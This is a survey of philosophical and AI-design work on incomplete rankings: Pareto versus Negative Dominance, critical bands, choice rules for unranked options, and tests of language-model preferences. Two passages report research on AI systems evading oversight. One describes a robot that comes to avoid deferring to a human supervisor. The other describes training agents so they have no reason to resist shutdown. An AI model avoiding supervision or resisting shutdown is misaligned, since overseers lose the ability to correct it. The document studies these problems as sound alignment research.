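An incomplete ranking can fully satisfy Pareto when outcomes are certain. But most actions have uncertain results, and if a designer drops completeness to save Pareto, an option with better prospects for everybody may no longer rank above the alternative. This problem grew out of a puzzle about a single person that the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010.

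### Opaque sweetening

Suppose a student cannot rank a career in law against one in poetry, and an extra dollar of salary on either side would not settle the matter. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, put Hare's puzzle to her as a choice between two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Law | Poetry |
| Sweetened | Poetry + $1 | Law + $1 |

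The sweetened gamble gives her the same chance of each career, with a dollar added, so it stochastically dominates the plain one and it seems she should prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, she will not prefer its result to the plain gamble's. On heads, for example, she would compare poetry plus a dollar with law. Several philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, conclude that she may take either gamble. They hold that nobody has to prefer a gamble whose result is not preferable in any state of the world.

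Francis and Gustafsson argue against that principle with an example about an apple, an orange and some poison. Someone who can't rank the two fruits considers four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble is the one above it with the poison and one of the fruits swapped between states. She can rank any fruit above poison, and it shouldn't matter which of two equally likely states brings which, so each gamble is as good as the one above it. By transitivity, G1 and G4 are equally good. Both give poison in state 3, and by the sure-thing principle she can ignore a state in which two gambles have the same result. So apple in state 1 and orange in state 2 is as good as the reverse, even though she cannot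 rank apples against oranges. Likewise, swapping law and poetry between heads and tails makes no difference to the student, so the extra dollar makes the sweetened gamble better.

### Two people and one coin

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, the first version of *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, devised a harder case with two people. Life a is an artist's, life b is a banker's, and a+ is a slightly better artist's life. Suppose a designer ranks outcomes with two value functions, which score the lives as follows:

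| Life | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| a+ | 11 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 10 |

Both functions put a+ above a, but they disagree about whether b is better than either. Ann and Ben now face one of two lotteries on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets a, Ben gets b | Ann gets b, Ben gets a |
| Lottery 2 | both get a+ | both get b |

Each of them has an even chance of a or b in Lottery 1, and an even chance of a+ or b in Lottery 2, so Lottery 2 offers both of them better prospects. It also has the higher expected value under both functions. Lottery 1 is worth 10 under each function, however the coin lands. In Lottery 2, two lives of a+ are worth 22 under the first function and 2 under the second, and two lives of b are worth 0 under the first and 20 under the second, so the expected value is 11 under each.

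But no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Two lives of a+ score higher than one of each under the first function (22 to 10) and lower under the second (2 to 10). Two lives of b score lower under the first and higher under the second. The functions disagree in all four comparisons, so all four are gaps.

Two principles about lotteries give opposite answers here:

- Personal Good, a premise of the theorem about critical bands: if everyone's chance of existing is the same in two lotteries, the one that gives some people clearly better prospects, and everyone else the same prospects, is better.
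- Negative Dominance: if no outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any outcome of another, the first lottery is not better than the second.

Personal Good extends Pareto to risk, and it makes Lottery 2 better. Under Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.

The case for Negative Dominance is that Ann and Ben will live through only one of a lottery's outcomes, not their average. If no outcome of one lottery is preferable to any outcome of its rival, it is hard to say what reason could require anyone to choose the first. In a complete ranking the principle is trivial, because it only rules out ranking a lottery above a rival whose worst outcome is at least as good as the lottery's best.

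Negative Dominance is weaker than the principle at issue in Hare's puzzle because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other, including outcomes from different results of the coin flip. Since law plus a dollar is better than law, the student can prefer the sweetened gamble without giving up Negative Dominance. This does not resolve the conflict in Ann and Ben's case.

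A designer who ranks lotteries by expected value under each function has already chosen Personal Good. If she instead lets a system take any action whose possible outcomes are not worse than those of the alternatives, the system could choose Lottery 1, even though Ann and Ben both prefer Lottery 2.

### The argument without the numbers

The conflict does not depend on the two value functions. Tarsney and colleagues derive it for any two lives a and b that form a gap:

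1. If two outcomes differ only in that one person has a in the first and b in the second, the outcomes form a gap too. So "one of each" is unranked against "both a" and against "both b".
2. Gaps survive small enough changes. Some slight improvement to one person's life in "both a" leaves it unranked against "one of each". (If only a slight worsening does, the argument runs the same way with the lotteries reversed.)
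3. Let Lottery 2 give Ann a+ and Ben a on heads, and b to both on tails. Ann has better prospects than in Lottery 1 and Ben has the same prospects, so by Personal Good it is better.
4. Every outcome of Lottery 2 is unranked against every outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance it is not better.

Pareto is too generous if it ranks one outcome above another whenever the first is better for someone and not worse for anyone, because this rule can produce a cycle once lives can form gaps. The rule therefore doesn't offer an escape at step 2, where it would rank a+ for Ann and a for Ben above a for Ann and b for Ben. Consider three outcomes for Ann, Ben and Carl, adapted from a cycle of gambles in Francis and Gustafsson: (a+, b, a), (a, a+, b) and (b, a, a+). The first is better than the second for Ann and not worse for the others. In the same way, the second ranks above the third because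 of Ben, and the third ranks above the first because of Carl. Tarsney and colleagues give a similar cycle and conclude that Pareto should require the better outcome to be at least as good for everyone, which is a stronger condition than not being worse.

Gaps between outcomes can also arise when people's lives are all comparable, because the outcomes distribute welfare differently. The same argument then works with groups in place of individuals. Suppose the designer scores outcomes by total welfare and by a second function that adds up −1/welfare, which gives strong priority to the worse-off. For a pair of people, (5, 2) scores 7 and −0.70, while (3, 3) scores 6 and about −0.67, so the two form a gap. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two pairs gets (5, 2) and which gets (3, 3). In the other, both pairs get (5, 2) on heads and (3, 3) on tails, except that one person gets 5.1 instead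 of 5 on heads. The second lottery improves that person's prospects and leaves everyone else's unchanged, yet none of its outcomes is ranked against any outcome of the first.

This version assumes that swapping (5, 2) for (3, 3) within one group leaves a gap whatever happens to everyone else. A defender of gaps could object that whether there is a gap depends on the whole distribution. Tarsney and colleagues reply that their argument needs only one case with the right structure, and that they know of no plausible incomplete ranking that lacks such a case. In their 2025 revision, they nevertheless claim to rule out only "many forms" of incompleteness in the moral ranking of outcomes and lotteries.

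### Populations of different sizes

For a designer who uses a critical band, the relevant gaps are between larger and smaller populations. Lederman and colleagues give an example in which Ann exists for certain and Ben and Carl each have a one-half chance of existing. Here it is with invented welfare levels:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched | Ann at 2, Ben and Carl at 3 | Ann at 2 |
| Spread | Ann and Ben at 2 | Ann and Carl at 2 |

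Ben and Carl do better in the bunched lottery if they exist, and Ann does equally well, so by Personal Good the bunched lottery is better.

With a critical band from 0 to 5, the expected values agree with that verdict. At critical level c, the bunched lottery is worth 5 − 2c and the spread one 4 − 2c. But the outcomes of the two lotteries can't be ranked against each other. The three people are worth 4 − c more than either pair, which changes from positive to negative as c rises past 4. Ann alone is worth c − 2 more, which changes from negative to positive as c rises past 2. Every comparison is therefore a gap, and Negative Dominance implies that the bunched lottery is not better.

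Narrowing the band does not remove the conflict unless the band shrinks to a point. With a band from 2 to 2.1, the same conflict appears if 2 becomes 2.04 and 3 becomes 2.05. Lederman and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Given their basic axioms for outcomes without risk, an expected multi-utility ranking that satisfies both Personal Good and Negative Dominance must use a single function f of welfare and a single critical level, which makes the ranking complete.

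This theorem derives Same-Population Completeness, whereas their theorem about critical bands assumes it. A designer who wants to leave (5, 2) and (3, 3) unranked therefore has to reject at least one of this theorem's premises.

### Negative Dominance against independence

Negative Dominance also causes trouble without any appeal to Pareto across people. In Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, a consumer likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer cannot rank either (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against the status quo, (0, 0). Suppose also that when only one kind of fruit is at stake, the consumer values a lottery at its average. Strong independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries, then leads to a surprising preference:

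1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is the same toss with oranges. By independence, an even chance of each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both are improvements, so the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
3. In the new lottery, (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples, so an even chance of the two is as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
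4. By independence, a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is therefore better than (0, 0).

This violates Negative Dominance, because neither result of the toss is better than (0, 0). Lederman shows that the problem remains if the consumer is cautious about risk, cares less about each additional apple, or can rank trades at sufficiently lopsided rates.

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. In the resulting theory, a lottery is as good as its average only if all its outcomes are comparable. The theory is consistent and respects stochastic dominance, but it has odd consequences. For example, the coin toss with apples is as good as the status quo, and so is the coin toss with oranges, but an even chance of facing one toss or the other is not. Lederman concedes that the usual explanation for violations of independence, that people value security, does not seem to apply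 here.

Weakening independence would not help with Ann and Ben, because the argument about them doesn't depend on it. A designer could keep both independence and Negative Dominance by ranking lotteries with a set of value functions that includes every one compatible with Pareto. Some of those functions give 1 to outcomes at least as good as a certain outcome and 0 to all others. If that outcome is "Ann gets a, Ben gets b", Lottery 1 scores at least 1/2 and Lottery 2 scores 0. Lottery 2 is then no longer better, so Personal Good fails.

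### Rejecting Negative Dominance

Tarsney and colleagues think that people committed to gaps would do best to give up Negative Dominance. This is easy for anyone who, like Broome, takes a gap to mean that it is indeterminate which option is better. Two lives of a+ are better than anything in Lottery 1 on the first value function, and two lives of b are on the second. So Lottery 2 definitely has an outcome better than some outcome of Lottery 1, though it is indeterminate which outcome of Lottery 2 that is. Tarsney and colleagues propose a weaker principle that requires only this, and they conjecture that it is compatible with Personal Good whenever a lottery has finitely many outcomes.

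Someone who believes in hard gaps cannot use that explanation, but Francis and Gustafsson offer another. An employee can choose either a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If she values money and vacation linearly, she would presumably prefer the definite offer, which is better than the average in both respects, even if she cannot rank it against either package in the toss. Francis and Gustafsson say that Negative Dominance puts far too much weight on whether one outcome is better than another overall, when she cares about money and free time.

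They describe a similar case about populations. Suppose the critical band runs from 0 to 5, and the choice is between ten people at welfare level 3 and a coin toss that produces either five or fifteen people at 3.1. For any critical level c in the band, the expected value is 30 − 10c for the ten people and 31 − 10c for the toss. The toss is better because its expected population is the same and its people are better off, even though neither of its possible results ranks above the ten people.

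A defender of Negative Dominance can answer that the employee will never receive the average package. This reply has some force for a single choice, but much less for a system that makes the same kind of choice many times. Suppose a system chooses between Lottery 1 and Lottery 2 for 1,000 pairs of people, with a separate coin for each pair. If it always picks Lottery 1, exactly half of the people get a and half get b, for a total of 10,000 under both functions. If it always picks Lottery 2, the total is higher than 10,000 under both functions as long as between 455 and 555 of the coins land heads, which has a probability of about 99.8%. So if the system treats Lottery 1 as acceptable and picks it each time, the outcome will almost certainly be worse under both functions than if it had always picked Lottery 2.

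Rejecting Negative Dominance means giving up deference to one's better-informed self. Schoenfield and others think that if an agent knows it would not prefer the result of an option once it had all the facts, it need not prefer the option now. An agent that rejects Negative Dominance has to prefer Lottery 2 while knowing that, after the toss, it will not think the result better than Lottery 1's. Francis and Gustafsson deny that this is a defect. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. Someone holding either ticket will certainly prefer one to the other after the toss, but should be indifferent beforehand. So agents should not copy every attitude they expect to have later, and defenders of deference need to explain why agents should copy a lack of preference.

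### Weakening Pareto for lotteries

The designer could instead keep Pareto for outcomes that are certain and reject Personal Good. One reason is that people do not benefit from how their lives might have gone, so it is unclear whether a lottery can be good for anyone. Another is the egalitarian objection that Personal Good ignores how people fare relative to one another.

Equality is little help in the original case, though, because Lottery 2 gives Ann and Ben the same life whichever way the coin lands. Tarsney and colleagues add that none of these reasons has anything to do with gaps. A designer who rejected Personal Good only to protect gaps would let her system choose an option with worse prospects for everyone, even though she wanted gaps in order to keep principles like Pareto.

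Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes give a stronger reason for doubt. Suppose a process creates one person, then two more, then four more, and so on, with a one-third chance of stopping after each step. In one version, the people created last have welfare −1 and everybody created before them has welfare 1. The last group always has one more member than all the earlier groups together, so total welfare is certain to be −1. In the other version, the signs are reversed, so the total is certain to be 1.

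Anyone who exists has a one-third chance of being in the last group. Each person therefore has a two-thirds chance of a good life in the first version, and only a one-third chance in the second. Personal Good ranks the first version higher, although its total welfare is certain to be lower. If more total welfare is better, this violates Negative Dominance, even though the ranking of outcomes has no gaps. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions. Personal Good seems more likely to be the one that fails, because here it also conflicts with the much weaker principle that one lottery is better than another if all its outcomes are better than all of the other's. The example does not refute Personal Good for finite lotteries, but it weakens the case for using the principle to rule out gaps.

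### Accepting completeness

Tarsney and colleagues expect many readers to keep both principles and conclude that there are no gaps. They also show that if the ranking of outcomes is complete, so is the ranking of lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. They assume that the ranking is transitive and respects stochastic dominance and Personal Good, and that any large enough group of possible people could realise any given level of overall value. For any such lottery, one can then replace the people in each outcome with a new group and move all the groups into a single state without changing anybody's prospects. Comparing two lotteries therefore reduces to comparing two outcomes, which the complete ranking already covers.

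This argument uses principles about risk to reach a conclusion about outcomes, which may be the wrong direction. The question of whether an artist's life is better than a banker's seems prior to any theory of lotteries. If there is independent reason to think that neither life is better and that they are not equally good, then perhaps at least one of the principles about risk is false, even if nobody can yet tell which.

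Accepting completeness also brings back the problems that gaps in the ranking were supposed to solve. For finite populations, the theorem leaves a single critical level, which implies either the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion. For infinite populations, Tarsney and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to streams such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), so a ranking cannot treat them as incomparable in every context. But no explicit complete ranking of such streams satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity, so a programmer who accepted the argument in full could not write down the ranking it requires.

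## Learning a partial order and acting on it

A designer who leaves some pairs of options unranked needs a further rule for how the system chooses between them. She also needs a way to teach the system which pairs are unranked, because the usual methods of collecting preferences can't record this.

### Six rules for a single choice

Suppose a system with a critical band from 0 to 5 must choose among three populations. P and R come from the Mere Addition Paradox, and S is the population that exists now.

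| Population | Members | Value | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 − 10c | 1,000 | 980 | 950 |
| R | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 − 1,000c | 3,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| S | 500 people at 3.5 | 1,750 − 500c | 1,750 | 750 | −750 |

Every pair changes order somewhere in the band, so all three pairs are gaps.

| Rule | What the system may choose |
|---|---|
| Pick anything unbeaten | P, R or S |
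| Pick only what some value function ranks first | P or R |
| Keep the status quo unless something is better | S |
| Do nothing | Whatever S turns into |
| Randomise | A lottery over some or all of the three |
| Ask a person | Whatever she says |

The most permissive rule allows S, although S is not the best option at any critical level. A coin toss between P and R is worth 2,000 − 505c, which is at least 225 more than S at every level in the band, so the system could do better than S by tossing a coin. A designer who accepts Negative Dominance would deny that the coin toss is better, because neither P nor R is better than S.

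The stricter rule excludes S, because R comes first below a critical level of about 2.02 and P comes first above it. When the options are gambles, decision theorists call the looser rule maximality and the stricter one e-admissibility. Benavoli and colleagues point out that both satisfy path independence, so choosing in stages does not change the result. But the stricter rule depends on more than the ranking. If the designer stores only the two ends of the band, every pair compares as before, because each value changes at a constant rate as c rises. If a population of 200 people at 8, worth 1,600 − 200c, is added to the options, it comes first when c is between about 1.75 and 3.16 but not at either end of the band. The system may therefore choose it only if she stored the whole band.

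The economist Truman Bewley proposed the status quo rule in the 1980s for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Here it makes the system keep S, the only option the stricter rule excludes. If the system had started with P or R, it would have kept that instead. The rule stops an agent from swapping back and forth across a gap, but it can paralyse the agent. Because the band's neutrality is greedy, the system would turn down a policy that raised the total welfare of existing people by 900,000 but added a million people at 4.

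Doing nothing differs from keeping the status quo if the status quo takes effort to maintain. Suppose everyone in S would fall from 3.5 to 3 without the system's help. Inaction would then be worth 1,500 − 500c, which is 250 less than S at every critical level. Inaction has an outcome, so the system has to rank it like any other option. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a robot takes no action when its actions are incomparable. But doing nothing is one of the three actions their robot compares, so the robot would still be choosing one of them.

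Randomising works badly if the system randomises over too many options. For example, an equal chance of P, R and S is worse than a coin toss between P and R at every critical level. The coin toss is itself unranked against both P and R, so the ranking doesn't require the system to randomise rather than pick one of them. The philosopher Kangyu Wang notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that randomising is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer. It seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student, who had to choose between his mother and the Free French. Randomising also weakens the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which matters for holding the agent accountable.

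Asking a person avoids these problems only if she can answer in time and has a preference. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one trip, and Wang observes that handing them all to the driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of the car. If the person cannot rank the options either, she may pick one arbitrarily, and the system might then record a preference she does not have.

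### What forced choices teach a system

Benavoli and colleagues model what happens when someone has to choose between options she cannot compare. She has two value functions, and when forced to choose she combines them, giving weight w to one and 1 − w to the other. She aims for a fixed weight t, but the weight she actually uses varies a little each time. The researchers draw it from a beta distribution with mean t and a strength parameter s, where a higher s means less variation. They prove that, if s is large, the probability that she picks x over y is approximately

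Φ(D / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)),

where d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two functions, D = td₁ + (1 − t)d₂ is the weighted average lead, and τ = √(t(1 − t)/s). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the probability is one-half when the average lead is zero.

For example, suppose t is 1/2 and s is 25, so that τ is 0.1. A legal career scores 10 and 0 on the two functions, and a clarinettist's career scores 0 and 9. Law leads by 0.5 on average, but d₁ − d₂ is 19, so she picks law only about 60% of the time. A slightly better legal career scores 10.6 and 0.4. It also leads the first legal career by 0.5 on average, but it is ahead on both functions, so she picks it over the first essentially every time.

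She is consistent wherever her two value functions agree, but a system that assumes she has only one will treat her reversals between law and the clarinet as mistakes. In the researchers' game about deferring to a human, deferring to someone who seems to make mistakes is never the best choice for a robot that is certain about her utility. Forcing her to choose can therefore lead a robot to avoid supervision by someone who has made no mistakes.

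Their remedy is to let the human say that two options are incomparable, and to give the robot a separate payoff for each value function. They prove that if she is rational, deferring to her is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better. This is weaker than the guarantee for a single utility function, under which an uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a rational human. Suppose the robot's proposal scores (10, 0) on two value functions and the status quo scores (0, 10). The researchers assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so deferring yields (0, 10) and acting at once yields (10, 0). Neither dominates the other, so a robot that is allowed to choose any undominated action may act without asking her.

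A system can also learn the two functions from a person's choices if she can keep more than one option. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, each option is described by a single number. When offered options 2.8 and 6.8, the simulated person keeps only 6.8, which scores higher on both functions. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because 6.8 scores higher on the first function (9.47 against 9.10) and 5.2 scores higher on the second (8.88 against 3.05). After 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered two functions that generate the same choices. This was an easy case because the options varied along one dimension and the learner assumed the right number of functions.

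Real people may be harder to learn from. Wang considers adding "incommensurable" as a survey answer, but doubts that most respondents could tell it apart from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on experts who can would make the data less representative.

The simulated method requires less of people than Wang's survey would. A respondent only has to say which options she would accept, and the learner can apply the small improvement test to her answers. If she keeps both X and Y, keeps both X+ and Y, but picks X+ over X, her answers suggest a gap, even if she doesn't know what a gap is. They do not prove it, because the coffee drinker who notices only large differences could answer the same way. Larger improvements distinguish the two cases. If X+ improves on X by more than twice the smallest difference the coffee drinker notices, she will always pick X+ over Y, whereas a respondent whose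 value functions conflict may still keep both after a much larger improvement.

### Why optimisers miss the difference between gaps and ties

Many AI systems already pursue several objectives at once. A self-driving car's planning software, for instance, scores each path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang argues that neither of the two standard ways of handling such objectives can identify a gap.

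The more common way to combine several objectives is to add up their scores with fixed weights. This gives every option a single number, so the ranking is complete. The alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards any option that another matches or beats on every objective and keeps the rest. Researchers used it to compare hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States on total deaths and regional differences in access. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

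A list of the remaining options does not show how they compare overall. For example, Pareto optimisation keeps both a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges, since each has more of one fruit. One shopper might be indifferent between them, another might be unable to compare them, and a third might clearly prefer one, but the list is the same for all three.

Measures of a model's uncertainty also can't establish that two options are incomparable. If a model gives each of two options a probability of one-half, it may be unsure which is better, or the options may be tied or incomparable.

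Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If all of them rank the same option first, the system prefers it. If their rankings conflict, the system reports a hard choice. Suppose the models assign an orange between 0.6 and 0.75 of the value of an apple. At 0.6, the bundle with 3 apples leads 5.4 to 5.2, but at 0.75 it trails 6 to 6.25. Adding a tenth of an apple to it does not end the disagreement, so the pair passes the small improvement test. Adding two oranges to the other bundle puts it ahead in every model.

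This is a multi-utility ranking with reward models as the value functions. Wang presents it as a concept, without testing whether it works, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. If the models' weights differ at all, two different bundles of apples and oranges can never tie in every model, so the ensemble would report a gap even where a shopper is indifferent. Reward models may also disagree because they were trained on too little data. Wang distinguishes this from a hard choice, where no single set of weights is correct even when nobody is uncertain, but conflicting scores look the same in both cases.

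An agent can identify a hard choice without resolving it. Wang argues that resolving it requires forming a preference through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by deciding what kind of person to be, so tossing a coin or falling back on a single reward model does not count. According to Wang, current AI agents cannot deliberate in this way because any changes they make to their objectives follow procedures that people designed. Letting them revise their objectives independently might make them more accountable, but also harder to interpret and more likely to drift from what people want. Wang leaves open whether developers should try.

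### Chang's Parity Framework

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang argues that machines should hand hard choices, which she defines as choices between options that are on a par, to people. She holds that a machine may toss a coin in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. In a hard choice, how the options compare never justifies a coin toss, though something else might, such as lack of time. The machine therefore has to distinguish hard choices from the other cases.

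*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) had already applied Chang's theory to the design, training and deployment of AI systems, although it treated the underlying problem as vagueness. Chang now leads a project to build AI systems based on the theory. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year effort with toy models. One application is recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice for the hiring committee, which clarifies what matters most. The committee's answer settles the choice and changes how the system evaluates later candidates.

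Suppose a system scores candidates using a range of weights, with productivity counting for between 40% and 60% of the score and teamwork for the rest. One candidate scores 8 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and another scores 5 and 7. The first is ahead if productivity counts for more than half and behind if it counts for less, so the system refers the choice to the committee. If the committee commits to giving productivity more weight, the system drops every productivity weight of 50% or below, and the first candidate ranks higher. Each commitment also settles other comparisons. In this case, the system will now rank a later candidate with scores of 7 and 5 above one with 6 and 6, a pair it would previously have flagged.

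The method requires people to report their commitments accurately. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. Someone can choose to be with Harry without committing to a life with him, in which case he is still on a par with Tom and Dick. If the hiring committee drifted into choosing the more productive candidate, the system should not change its weights. But the committee makes the same choice either way, and its members may not know, or may disagree about, whether they committed or drifted.

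Even when neither option is worse, a system has good reason to leave a personal decision to the person concerned. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), a profile in a student newspaper, the interviewer objected that an AI that ignores parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child never becomes the person she would have made herself into. This argument applies less clearly to an official who uses software to allocate livers, since the decision mainly shapes other people's lives.

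Wang agrees that AI systems should take hard choices into account but has several objections to Chang's argument. Chang does not specify which kind of AI the argument covers, and advanced language models can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. Chang also does not explain why machines need this ability, given that people have long relied on ordinary software without it. And Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, although in Wang's view no current machine responds to reasons. Wang also objects that Chang offers no constructive proposal, but the Oxford project at least partly answers this objection.

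### Gaps and cycles in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of language models are complete and transitive. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has a normally distributed utility, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

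Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² its variance.

Cycles became rarer as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided every pair. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. But 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so a rate just under 1% could still mean about 200,000 cycles. Random triples are also a weak test of spectrum arguments, which predict cycles in carefully built chains of similar options.

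The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently and consistently a model chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. But the models had to choose, so the experiment could not directly record options that a model had not ranked.

Some apparent ties in their data might be gaps. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered only $1,000. The researchers conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they find that counting such answers as 50–50 makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But a gap would also produce 50–50 answers. Offering $3,100 instead would help distinguish a tie from a gap. If the money and the car were tied at $3,000, the model should now choose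 the money, but if there were a gap, it might still answer "A" in both orders.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later confirmed that forced choices fit a single ranking well. It covers seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average, and never less than 88.9%. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that noise around one ranking cannot explain models' inconsistencies, because a ranking can predict most choices and still fail systematically on the close ones.

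Allowing neutral answers changes the picture. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared lives from different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and on a four-point scale without one. GPT-4o valued the lives equally when it had the neutral option but ranked the countries when it didn't. At least part of the apparent ranking therefore came from the format of the question.

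*Mind the Gap* (2026) comes closest to measuring gaps in a model's preference ordering. Its experiments let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing a side. Across models, 48.2% to 100% of stated-preference answers were neutral. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. "Equal Preference" describes a tie, but "Depends" could mean either a gap or a lack of detail in the question. The researchers then excluded all neutral answers because the rest of their analysis required complete rankings.

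These results show that forced choices hide a great deal of neutrality, but they don't show how much of that neutrality consists of gaps. Wang argues that no study has shown that a language model identifies options as incommensurable, and that behaviour alone could not show this. If the small improvement test is a fair test for people, the second claim is too strong, because a researcher can apply the same test to a model's answers.

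Developers increasingly let a language-model agent estimate what its user would pay for things and then fit a utility function to the estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether such estimates are consistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. They found that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' judgements. A system that consults a language model instead of its user may therefore find conflicts that are not in the user's own preferences.

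### Training an agent to have gaps

Developers may also be able to train agents to have gaps in their preferences. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tried this with simple agents that move around a small grid and collect coins. An agent can make an episode last longer by pressing a button that delays its shutdown. The researchers wanted to train an agent that collects coins well but has no preference between shorter and longer episodes, and so has no reason to resist shutdown.

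The reward counts coins as a share of the most the agent could have collected in an episode of the same length, so a longer episode with more coins available brings no advantage. The reward also shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. Agents trained this way collected coins efficiently and chose between lengths almost at random, while agents rewarded only for coins settled on one length.

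An indifferent agent might also choose at random. Better evidence for a gap is that the agent prefers more coins when it compares episodes of the same length, but the reward gives it no incentive to switch lengths for extra coins. The small improvement test is a check for this pattern. The training signal is still an ordinary number that ranks every series of episodes completely, so a complete objective over many episodes can produce an agent whose choices within each episode look incomplete.

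## Money-pump arguments against incomplete and cyclic preferences

The money-pump argument against incomplete or cyclic preferences is that they may permit every choice in a series that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept. Many writers on AI have concluded from such arguments that any sufficiently advanced system will have complete and transitive preferences, whatever its designer intended.

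### Two switches across a gap

Suppose a system with a critical band from 0 to 5 is planning a settlement. Under its current plan, P+, ten people live at welfare 101. It may switch to R, and then from R to P, in which the same ten people live at welfare 100.

| Plan | Members | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | 10 people at 101 | 1,010 | 960 |
| R | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
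| P | the same 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 950 |

R has the highest value at one end of the band and the lowest at the other, so it is unranked against both P+ and P. A system that may choose any option that no other option beats may therefore switch from P+ to R and then from R to P. It ends with P, although it could have kept P+, which is better for all ten people. The designer allowed gaps in the ranking to keep Pareto, but the two switches together violate it, even though neither does on its own.

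The loss can be much larger than one point per person. R is also unranked against ten people at −100, so two switches could take the system from ten excellent lives to ten terrible ones.

The system doesn't have to make either switch, though. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of pump non-forcing, because at some step the agent could decline without acting against its preferences. If the system tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends with P a quarter of the time. Gustafsson adds that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit the agent, since the exploiter may only end up trading one thing for another. The designer still has a problem, because the ten people lose whether or not anyone profits.

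### Switches around a cycle

A system with cyclic preferences is in a worse position. Suppose it ranks Q (ten people at 101 and 990 at 1) above P, R above Q, and P above R, as the three principles in the Mere Addition Paradox require. It starts with P, switches to Q, then to R, and then to P−, in which the original ten people live at 99. The last switch assumes that P− is still better than R. Gustafsson defends the general principle that an agent that prefers one thing to another should still prefer the first after some small enough worsening of it.

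The ten people end at 99 when they could have stayed at 100. This time the system preferred every switch it made, so declining any of them would have meant choosing a less preferred option. In the 1955 example that began this literature, an academic with cyclic preferences pays a dean $20 three times to exchange one job offer for another. The academic ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

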